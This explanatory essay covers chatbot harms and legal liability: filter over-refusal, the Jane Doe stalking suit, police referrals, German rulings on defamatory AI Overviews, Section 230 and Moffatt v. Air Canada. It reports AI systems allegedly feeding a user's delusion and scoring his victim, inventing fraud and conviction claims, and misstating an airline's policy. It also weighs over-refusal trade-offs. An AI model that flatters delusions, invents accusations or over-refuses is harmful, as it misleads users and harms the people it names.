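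Providers sometimes over-refuse deliberately. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. Historians and reporters will lose a convenient source, and someone who wants to copy an attack will have to do more of the research alone. That trade seems reasonable for details about weapons, but it would not be for the history of the attacks or what might have prevented them.

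A death can bring a lawsuit and headlines, while a nurse who gets no answer will probably just look it up elsewhere, so providers have a reason to filter strictly. But users who are refused too often may switch to a competitor, which gives providers a commercial reason to be lenient. An outsider judging a filter's threshold needs to know both how often it lets harmful answers through and how often it blocks acceptable ones, because a company can easily improve one rate by letting the other get worse.

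### Correcting one answer and leaving its variants

Suppose Fell Outdoor learns that its bot has promised customers sixty days to return a tent, when the policy allows thirty. The shop adds a fixed, correct reply to the question "How long do I have to return a tent?" Then a customer writes, "I bought my tent six weeks ago. Can I still send it back?" The bot may still say yes, because the fix covers only one wording of the question and doesn't correct the cause of the error.

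A social network can delete a post and search for copies, but a model writes each answer afresh, so there is no stored answer to delete. If a shop's chatbot wrongly offers sixty days for returns because last year's policy is still on the shop's server, removing that page should fix most versions of the answer. If the model invented the figure, the shop can put the correct policy in the system prompt, which will help but may not always work. Retraining might correct the model's tendency to invent such figures, but it is usually a job for the developer and can change other answers too.

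A filter could instead block every reply that mentions a period longer than thirty days. It would catch many of the variants, but it would also cause over-refusals, such as blocking a correct reply about a two-year guarantee.

Google's removal of AI summaries for two searches about liver tests had the same weakness as the fixed reply. The provider should test a correction with many wordings, trying each one several times. If one reply in ten is still faulty and the replies are independent, someone who asks 20 times has about a 12% chance of seeing no error. The provider should also keep the test questions and reuse them whenever the model or the underlying data changes.

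### An alleged stalker's account

Detecting a problem is not much use if nobody acts on it properly. That was one of the complaints about the flagged messages in Adam Raine's chats, and it is central to a lawsuit that a woman filed as Jane Doe in San Francisco in April 2026. According to her lawyers' complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. She alleges that GPT-4o encouraged the 53-year-old entrepreneur's delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. She also alleges that it wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a psychologist, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

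On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day "after carefully reviewing" the account. The next day it restored the account and apologised for closing it by mistake. Doe knows about these exchanges because he secretly copied her into his emails. She says he then sent OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave her full name, and that the team replied with advice about logging in.

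On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, identified the man and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. She alleges that over the next two months he left her threatening voicemails and sent her and her family a message, encoded using ChatGPT, suggesting that she might be dead. Police arrested him in January, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but in April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

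OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the claims, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI dated the suspension to 8 April, "when it was first informed of the situation". That claim is hard to reconcile with Doe's report in November, unless by "the situation" OpenAI meant the man's imminent release.

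On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. The emergency order did not find that her allegations were true. OpenAI had objected that barring the account's user from ChatGPT entirely could violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a legal blog, shares that concern because the man had no chance to speak at the hearing. It adds that OpenAI could have cut him off voluntarily without raising that problem.

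Some of Doe's most alarming evidence is weaker than it first appears. She had not seen the chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers write that an employee restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but they know the title from a screenshot the man sent her about four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The conversation may not have existed when the employee looked. The Volokh Conspiracy guesses that another alarming title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnoea suffocate their babies in the womb. The complaint's list of his files supports that guess, because one file has almost exactly that theory as its title.

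His strange medical writing may therefore have falsely triggered the weapons flag, and the employee may have been right to clear it. If so, the mistake was to consider only weapons when the same account contained psychological scores for a named woman. The chat logs and OpenAI's review notes should settle this.

Doe's own report is stronger evidence against OpenAI. She identified herself and the man, gave his email address, and described what he was doing, so OpenAI did not have to rely on a filter or guess what a title meant. Whether or not such a report creates a legal duty to act, a company that offers a complaint channel should at least make sure that someone who can suspend accounts reads such reports.

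### Telling the police or a relative

Doe also argues that OpenAI should have warned the people her former boyfriend had named as targets. OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. That threshold drew severe criticism in February 2026 after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police allege an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life.

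OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June, after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. Employees debated whether to tell the police, according to CGTN (2026), but the company decided the chats did not meet its threshold for doing so. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning". She added that the company had since loosened its criteria, so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would report the same account under the new criteria. OpenAI discovered that the suspect had used a second account only after her name became public.

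The letter is strong evidence that the old threshold was too high for this case. It cannot show whether the new one is right, because that depends on how many other accounts that meet the looser criteria belong to people who would never hurt anyone. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Bot Mutiny notes that it gave no breakdown. Without naming anyone, the company could publish how many of those referrals led police to a real threat.

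Human review reduces the number of false reports, but probably not to zero. If reviewers judged 95% of the 10,940 alarms in the earlier example correctly, they would report about 900 dangerous conversations and 500 harmless ones. More than a third of the people reported would have done nothing dangerous. Some would have written a thriller or vented about an ex-husband, and a visit from armed police can itself cause harm.

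A Florida case shows how serious the consequences can be for the user. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman facing a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. According to an arrest report quoted in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and a person reviewed them before the police became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Reporting her may have prevented an attack, or she may have been writing to Claude as she would in a diary, with no intention of acting.

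The case for reporting is that the potential victim has no other protection. Doe could have changed her routine or sought a court order sooner if OpenAI had warned her. Therapists in some places have to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and it's hard to see why a company that reads the same threat should keep quiet. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what they meant, while a reviewer has only the text and may not know the user's real name. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

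Privacy also matters for safety, because people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them if they expect a chatbot to report them, and then the chatbot can't calm them down or suggest help. Reviewing chats also intrudes on users who are never reported. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent. A provider that reads chats for safety should say so plainly before users start confiding in the chatbot.

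These arguments support a high threshold for calthe police, but they don't justify never reporting anyone. A provider could require a specific threat or a pattern over several days, and agreement between two reviewers, before it reports anyone. It could also act more readily on a victim's complaint than on a filter's alert, since the victim can supply facts that are missing from the chat.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer feature that lets adult users nominate another adult, who must accept, to be alerted in a crisis. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, before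 the company sends an alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no details from the chat.

Because the user agrees in advance, this avoids much of the privacy problem, as well as sending police to someone who may be frightened of them. But people with nobody to nominate get no benefit, and an hour may be too long in an emergency. Teenagers with linked accounts have less choice, because the alert goes to a parent, who may be part of the problem. The same approach would do little about threats to others, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to nominate a person who might stop it.

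## Whether an AI answer is the company's own statement

A newspaper that prints a claim that a shop cheats its customers is legally responsible for that claim. When a search engine lists a web page that makes the same claim, the page's author is usually responsible, and the search engine has to act only after a complaint, if at all. An AI summary resembles both cases, because the search company's system writes the words but takes much of the material from other people's pages. The comparison a court chooses affects whether a provider must prevent false accusations or only correct them, and whether the people accused can claim damages.

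The argument for treating the summary as the company's own statement has three steps:

1. Whoever composes and publishes a statement answers for it.
2. The company's system composes the summary.
3. So the company answers for the summary.

The conclusion also assumes that a company is the author of whatever its system writes. This is easy to accept for a bank's automatic letters, because somebody at the bank approved the text. But nobody at Google chooses the words of a particular AI Overview or knows what it will contain. The usual reply is that Google should bear the risk because it chose to publish text that nobody had read, and the person accused in that text had no part in the choice.

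Opponents dispute the second step. They argue that the system only processes other people's pages at a user's request. The user picks the subject, the facts come from the pages, and the model changes how those facts are presented, much as an index or a translation does.

Answering for a statement can mean having to stop repeating it, correct it after a complaint, or pay for the damage. German courts can order a company to stop without finding it at fault, while American libel law normally requires some fault before anyone pays damages. A court could therefore agree that a company answers for its AI's output and still award the victim no money.

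### The Munich judgment

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court applied a version of this argument to Google (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). One claimant was a publishing house that has twelve imprints and sells through the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other was one of its companies, GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") produced an AI Overview. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The summary began with "yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed signs of the scam, such as luring people into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid being traced. It advised readers to refuse unjustified demands for payment and get legal help. Six days later, the same search produced a different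 summary that also began with "yes" and described bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people could not remember.

Both summaries connected the shop with unrelated companies. They cited a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the claimants. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no evidence of one.

Google handled the complaint badly. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February by post and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

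The summary eventually changed to warn readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that a ban was no longer necessary. The court disagreed because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that the old claims would return.

The court gave several reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own statements. Google's system had worded and structured them itself, from the opening "yes" to the closing advice, and only Google could influence the algorithms. Above all, the summaries contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked the text, at least against those pages, whereas a search engine cannot easily check whether a stranger's web page is true.

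Another reason was that the publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article had not accused them of anything. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, people harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no way to stop it.

Google relied on earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court replied that links already make the internet usable and that AI summaries are an optional extra. It also rejected Google's argument that users can check the links themselves.

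The strongest of these reasons is that the accusation had no source. The summary's own wording is a weaker reason, since a translator also chooses the words and we don't usually treat the translator as the accuser. The point about checking is right for a single disputed summary, which an employee could compare with its sources in a few minutes. It is weaker for billions of summaries, which would need automatic checkers, because Agnoli and colleagues found that such checkers can miss support that people see.

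### What Munich left open

The court called Google directly responsible, which would normally mean responsible from the moment a summary appears. But it also wrote that Google's duty to check might begin only after somebody has pointed out a possible violation. It did not have to decide between the two, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It rejected a narrower duty that would cover only obvious violations.

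If Google's duty began when a summary appeared, the company would be under pressure to filter accusations in advance, or to show no summaries for searches that pair a name with "scam". If the duty began with a complaint, Google would need staff to read complaints and compare the disputed text with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the German rulings, suggests that this duty to review complaints may matter more to search companies than whether a summary is their own statement.

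The judgment also covers more than invented claims. The court banned the claim that the shop fails to unlock digital content people have paid for, even though Google had pointed to bad reviews of the publisher, including some from customers who had paid for subscriptions and not received them. Because the claim was damaging, Google had to show that it was probably true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

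This part of the ruling is easier to criticise. People deciding where to shop have good reason to want a summary of customer reviews. Google might be able to provide one by attributing the claims to customers ("several customers complain that..."), which is also more accurate than stating them as fact. But the judgment does not settle whether that wording would be lawful.

The court's treatment of free speech is also a little awkward. It classed some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than statements of fact, but gave Google's interest in expressing them little weight, partly because they came from an algorithm and were not anyone's conviction. The court therefore held Google responsible for the words as its own while hardly treating them as Google's opinion. These positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for what its system does even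 if the output expresses nobody's beliefs. But they suggest that the label "own statement" assigns responsibility to whoever controls the system and does little to identify who is really speaking.

This was an interim ruling on limited evidence, and it awarded no damages. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that linking them with a particular debt collector was false. LG München I also refused to ban a claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because it found no such statement in the summaries. However, the first summary, as reproduced in the ruling, seems to end with almost exactly those words.

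### EU intermediary protection

Intermediary protection spares a service from liability for content that others supply. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects companies that transmit, temporarily copy or store other people's information. For example, a company that stores a user's post is not liable for it if the company does not know the post is illegal and removes it quickly after finding out.

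This protection fits a video site or a discussion forum well. It fits AI summaries less well, because the user supplies only a question and the people who wrote the source pages did not ask Google to store the summary. The Munich court held that Google could not rely on the protection because Google had done more than store other people's content.

The publishers might have won their order even if the protection had applied. The court noted that the Act still lets judges order a protected company to stop or prevent a violation. The protection therefore matters more for damages, and for what a company has to do before anyone complains, than for orders like this one.

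### The Berlin decision

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. In LG Berlin II (2026) (case 52 O 62/26 eV), a perfume company argued that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly because AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its scents. When someone asked for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins) of a named perfume, the system named sellers of imitations and linked to their websites.

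The court rejected both claims. Under EU trademark law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls the use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user would see the AI text as merely a new format for search results ("ein neues Suchergebnisformat"). They found that Google did not steer the content or adopt it as its own. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume company are not competitors, and Google earned nothing from the links in the text.

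The cases raised different legal questions, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the Munich ruling. A summary could be Google's own statement without being Google's advertising for perfume. A newspaper that publishes an article about imitation scents is responsible for its accuracy, but it has not used the brand names to sell perfume. The Munich court also held Google responsible mainly because of an invented claim, whereas the perfume company did not base its case on one. The company expressly declined to argue that Google had failed to act after learning of a violation by others, while Google had left the Munich publishers' complaints unanswered for weeks.

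The courts disagree about what users understand and how much Google controls. The Munich court held that only Google could influence the system, while the Berlin court held that the content depended entirely on which published information matched the search and that Google had no influence on the choice of sources.

The Munich court has the better argument on control. Google designs the ranking that selects the pages, and it limited satire in its summaries after the errors of 2024, so it has some influence over their sources. The Berlin judges were right that nothing suggested Google favoured its advertisers, and that may have been enough to decide the trademark case.

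Both courts relied on their own idea of a reasonable user, and neither cited a survey, although what users understand is a question of fact. An experiment could settle much of that question by showing people a summary and asking who they think is making the claim.

Grünecker argues that Berlin's approach is closer to how AI search works. The firm warns that if every generated answer counts as the provider's own, providers will block too much. It also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not assume that model providers author every output. The code is weak evidence because rules on transparency can leave the question of liability open. The warning about blocking is more serious. Someone who receives a suspicious bill from a real swindler benefits from a summary that identifies the swindle, and a provider afraid of liability might remove it.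 Google's later summary for Verlagshaus24 shows that a provider can correct an accusation without refusing to discuss the subject.

### Later German rulings and the appeals

In September a court in Aachen extended the Munich court's reasoning to Google's AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor, formerly a professor at a university hospital, whom Google confused with another former professor. A search for his name and the German word for suspension from work produced an answer that attributed to him the other man's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment disputes.

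The doctor complained the same day, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also had no effect. On 24 September, less than four weeks after he discovered the statements, the court banned them (case 8 O 268/26). The judges held that Google could easily have checked them, because entering the doctor's objections into its own AI would have revealed the error.

That is a poor test of truth, because a sycophantic model might also agree with a false objection from someone who really had been convicted. But the result seems right, since Google had two detailed complaints and the original articles evidently concerned someone else.

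Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes a growing number of similar German decisions. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI summary could in principle breach competition law. The same month, a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to a claim a chatbot had invented. In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm reached a related result under unfair competition law. Vetrugno calls this convergence, but the list leaves out Berlin. The decisions also rest on different laws, so they show more a tendency than a settled rule.

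Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on 12 June that Google had announced it would appeal the Munich ruling. There seems to be no appeal decision yet. An appeal in the interim case could go no further than Munich's higher regional court, because German procedure does not allow interim injunctions to reach the Federal Court of Justice. The Federal Court of Justice could still consider the dispute if the parties took it through full proceedings.

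The Hamm case may reach the Federal Court of Justice sooner, because the judges allowed an appeal. A decision there would strongly influence courts across Germany. But because the case concerns unfair competition, the decision might not establish when a search company has to check a statement about a person's reputation.

### Section 230 and who created the content

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. After the ruling, services that didn't moderate seemed less likely to be held liable. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided.

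The protection depends on who provided the information. The law defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so the same content can have more than one provider. A newspaper's website, for example, is protected for its readers' comments but not for its own articles.

Courts have had to decide how much a service can do to other people's content before it becomes a co-developer. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website for people seeking flatmates had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site made users state their sex and whether they had children, and the court refused to protect the site for those questions, which allegedly broke housing law. It did protect the site for whatever users wrote in an open comments box.

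There is a respectable argument that Section 230 covers AI summaries, because courts have protected search engines even when they process other people's content quite actively. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), Google's extract from a legal document ran a man's name together with a neighbouring case about indecency with a child. The extract gave a false impression, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from others and Google had only arranged them automatically. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), another appeals court protected search companies that had turned dishonest locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. If converting text into a map doesn't create new information, condensing ten pages into a paragraph might not either.

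The user is the real author of some chatbot replies, such as a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot's offer to sell a car for one dollar. It would be odd to treat the chatbot's developer as the creator of that offer.

The argument against coverage starts with the wording of the law, which gives protection only when another person provided the information. When a model invents a conviction, nobody else provided it. Under the Roommates.com test, the Munich summaries fairly clearly fall outside the protection, because Google's system added the false connection that made them unlawful. The law firm's article was a warning about a different company. The O'Kroley extract is the closest counterexample, but it only placed two pieces of text side by side, whereas the AI summaries stated a connection.

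A developer has an even weaker claim to protection when its chatbot answers from training alone. The developer can say that the model learned from millions of pages written by other people, but perhaps none of those people made the accusation in the chatbot's answer. Novelists also learn from other people's books, and we don't treat the writers they have read as having provided their novels.

The law's purpose also weighs against covering AI answers, though less clearly. Congress wanted services to be able to remove bad posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed. A provider that moderates its own model's answers is improving its own product, so it arguably doesn't need immunity as an incentive. Supporters of coverage can reply that fear of lawsuits will make providers refuse legitimate questions about companies and public figures, and that small developers could not afford to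 defend themselves.

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Their opinion is evidence of what they wanted, but courts apply the text that Congress passed. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection. The court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

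No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the law covers text that a model writes. OpenAI won an early libel case, Walters v. OpenAI, but the court did not rule on this question. People who sue over chatbots can also argue that the software is a defective product, which raises separate questions about who made and supplied it.

Losing the protection would not make a company liable for every error. Someone suing for libel would have to show that the statement was false and damaging, that it reached other people, and that the company was at fault. For a public figure, this usually means proving that the company knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. That test is hard to apply when no employee read the statement before it appeared, though a detailed complaint could give the company that knowledge if the AI later repeated the accusation.

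### Starbuck and Wolf River

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. According to Claims Journal, an insurance news site, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. The claims concern Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it.

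On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed. At this stage an American judge generally assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Adams relied on ordinary libel law and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling therefore does not establish that Bard's answers were Google's own statements, or that Google defamed anyone.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and cites chatbot answers to that effect. Adams declined to dismiss this theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence, because she could not rule out that the AI can examine its own programming. But the chatbot's answers are weak evidence, because a model can generate a plausible account of its own design just as it can generate a plausible criminal record, and a leading question makes such an account more likely.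 Google's training records and internal messages would be much better evidence.

The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, resembles the Munich one more closely. Wolf River sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says no such lawsuit existed, although the attorney general had sued other companies in the solar business. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it is claiming more than $100 million.

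Google moved the case from state to federal court, and Wolf River tried to have it sent back. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was responsible for the summary.

If the allegations are true, Wolf River's case is the better test of the argument. A solar installer is less likely than a well-known activist to count as a public figure, so it may not have to prove that Google knew the claim was false. Cancelled contracts are also easier to measure than damage to a controversial reputation. A court could also compare the summary with its linked pages to see whether anyone else had made the accusation.

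### From a link to an invented claim

Suppose a local blog falsely reports that inspectors closed a bakery because of rats. A search engine might pass this report on in several ways. In the last row of the table, the blog instead reports accurately on a different bakery, but the AI summary confuses the two bakeries.

| What the search engine shows | Who chose the words? | Who first accused this bakery? |
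|---|---|---|
| A link to the blog | The blogger | The blogger |
| A quoted snippet: "Inspectors closed the bakery" | The blogger, though the search engine chose the extract | The blogger |
| An autocomplete suggestion that adds "rats" to the bakery's name | Mostly other users, through their searches | Nobody has quite made an accusation |
| A faithful AI summary of the false report | The search engine's system | The blogger |
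| An invented claim, after a mix-up with another bakery | The search engine's system | The search engine's system |

The argument fails for links because the search engine did not write the linked content. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act on a search result only once it has specific notice of an obvious violation. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects the search engine even after a complaint.

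A fair snippet changes little. The search engine chooses which words to quote, and a bad choice can mislead, as in O'Kroley's case. But a reader can see that the words come from the blog, and the baker can ask the blogger to correct them.

A court can treat a statement as a company's own and still make the company's duties depend on notice. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice treated autocomplete suggestions as the search engine operator's own content because its software works out which words to combine. Yet the court held that the operator normally has to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich court left open the possibility of taking the same approach to AI summaries.

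The faithful summary is the hardest case. Under the three-step argument, the search company would be answerable because its system composed the sentence. Traditional libel law supports this, since someone who repeats a false accusation can be as liable as the person who first made it. But under the Roommates.com test, the search company could argue that the blogger supplied everything that made the sentence unlawful. The baker can also sue the blogger, so the Munich court's concern about victims with no other remedy is much weaker here, unless the blogger is anonymous or abroad.

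A duty to act after a complaint seems fairest for such summaries. The summary matches the blog, so the search company could not be expected to know the report was false until the baker told it. Before then, it could reduce the harm by attributing the claim ("a local blog reports that...") instead of stating it as fact. After the complaint, it could leave the accusation out of its summary while it checks, and people could still find the blog in the ordinary results.

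The argument is strongest for the invented claim. The blogger told the truth about another bakery, so only the search company can be held responsible for the accusation. The company should at least have to remove the claim promptly, whether or not it is obviously false, and take reasonable steps to stop reworded versions from appearing. It is less clear whether the company should also pay for the customers the baker lost before she complained. That should probably depend on how easily it could have caught the mix-up, for example by noticing that the two bakeries had different addresses.

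## How responsibility divides among developer, deployer and user

The baker with the false rat story had one company to complain to, but an airline's or a shop's chatbot usually has at least two companies behind it. They can blame each other, or the customer who typed the question.

People use the word "responsible" for four different things, which may not all apply to the same party. Suppose a developer updates the model that Fell Outdoor rents for its bot, and the next morning the bot tells a customer that she has sixty days to return her tent instead of thirty. The update *caused* the wrong answer. The shop *could have prevented* it by testing the bot every night. Perhaps nobody is *to blame*, since hardly any shop runs nightly tests and the developer had good reason to think the update was an improvement. But the shop may still be *liable*, meaning a court could make it honour the sixty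 days.

To judge blame, it helps to ask what each party knew, what it controlled and what prevention would have cost. The American judge Learned Hand turned the question of cost into a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. By this test, a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, the comparison is with the losses it would avoid.

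A shop and the developer of its chatbot can both be careless about the same wrong answer. If 3,000 customers a year ask Fell Outdoor's bot about returns, 2% of them get a wrong answer, and each wrong answer costs the customer $50, the expected loss is $3,000 a year. If $300 worth of testing would halve the errors, it would save customers $1,500, so the shop would be careless to skip it. Nobody would expect the shop to spend millions training a better model. But a developer that serves 10,000 such shops could save their customers $15 million a year by halving the errors, so even a $1 million improvement would be worth making.

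Juries don't do this arithmetic, and nobody knows P for most chatbots. The formula still shows why a deployer's knowledge matters. A shop that has never had a complaint may reasonably assume that errors are rare, but it can't assume that after ten complaints in a month.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a deployer concerns Air Canada's website chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt looked on the site for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests made after the journey.

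Moffatt booked outbound and return flights for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline did not refund the difference. It says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

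Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave the customer untrue or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

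Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This argument is weak because companies are normally responsible for what their human agents tell customers. The case's famous description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions came from the tribunal rather than the airline. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was suggesting this "in effect", and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

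The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The award came to $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36, so an adding error seems to have cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

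The ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. Sookman (2024), in a comment also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. A deployer that could show test results and evidence that it corrected errors promptly might be better able to rebut a claim of carelessness.

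Still, the result seems right, because Air Canada knew its own policy, controlled its own website and could have prevented the loss with one correct sentence. The decision does not mention who supplied the chatbot, so it gives no guidance on how an airline and its supplier should divide the damages.

### What a small firm can control in a rented model

Fell Outdoor cannot retrain the model, inspect its training data or remove its tendency to guess. It may not know that its software vendor has moved to a different model. But it chooses what the bot is for, and it can correct its own documents, read a sample of conversations each week and pass difficult questions to a person. Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, which would prevent a sudden change until the developer retires that version.

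Business Law Today advises companies to adopt internal policies, warn customers about limitations and train their systems to give accurate results. A deployer such as a camping shop can do little of that training, unless "train" means giving the chatbot the right documents.

It still makes sense to let the customer claim from the shop, because she chose the shop and has probably never heard of the developer, which the shop chose as its supplier. Customers likewise expect a restaurant to take responsibility for its soup, even though it can't see inside a sealed tin of tomatoes. The shop can in theory recover the money from whoever made the faulty part, but a small firm usually has to accept a developer's standard terms, which commonly limit what the developer will pay. The small firm then bears the loss but can't repair the model.

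That is a reason for the shop to give its bot a narrow task, as Los Angeles did with its city chatbots, and perhaps for lawmakers to stop large developers from passing on all the risk. It does not justify leaving the customer with the loss, since she controls even less than the shop does.

### What claimants must prove against a developer

People who sue a developer over an injury mostly rely on three legal theories. One is *design defect*, which means that the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous, not just one badly made item. California courts use two tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is how Adam Raine's parents describe ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers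 whether a safer design was feasible. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design.

Under *failure to warn*, a company is liable if it did not adequately warn customers of a danger that it knew or could have known about, and that ordinary users would not recognise. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, as in Moffatt's case.

The difference matters because liability for a design defect is strict, so the claimant need not prove carelessness. But strict liability traditionally covers products, not services. If ChatGPT is a service, the families have to show that OpenAI behaved unreasonably, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence for that.

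### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the first important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. She refused to dismiss most of the claims in a case against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

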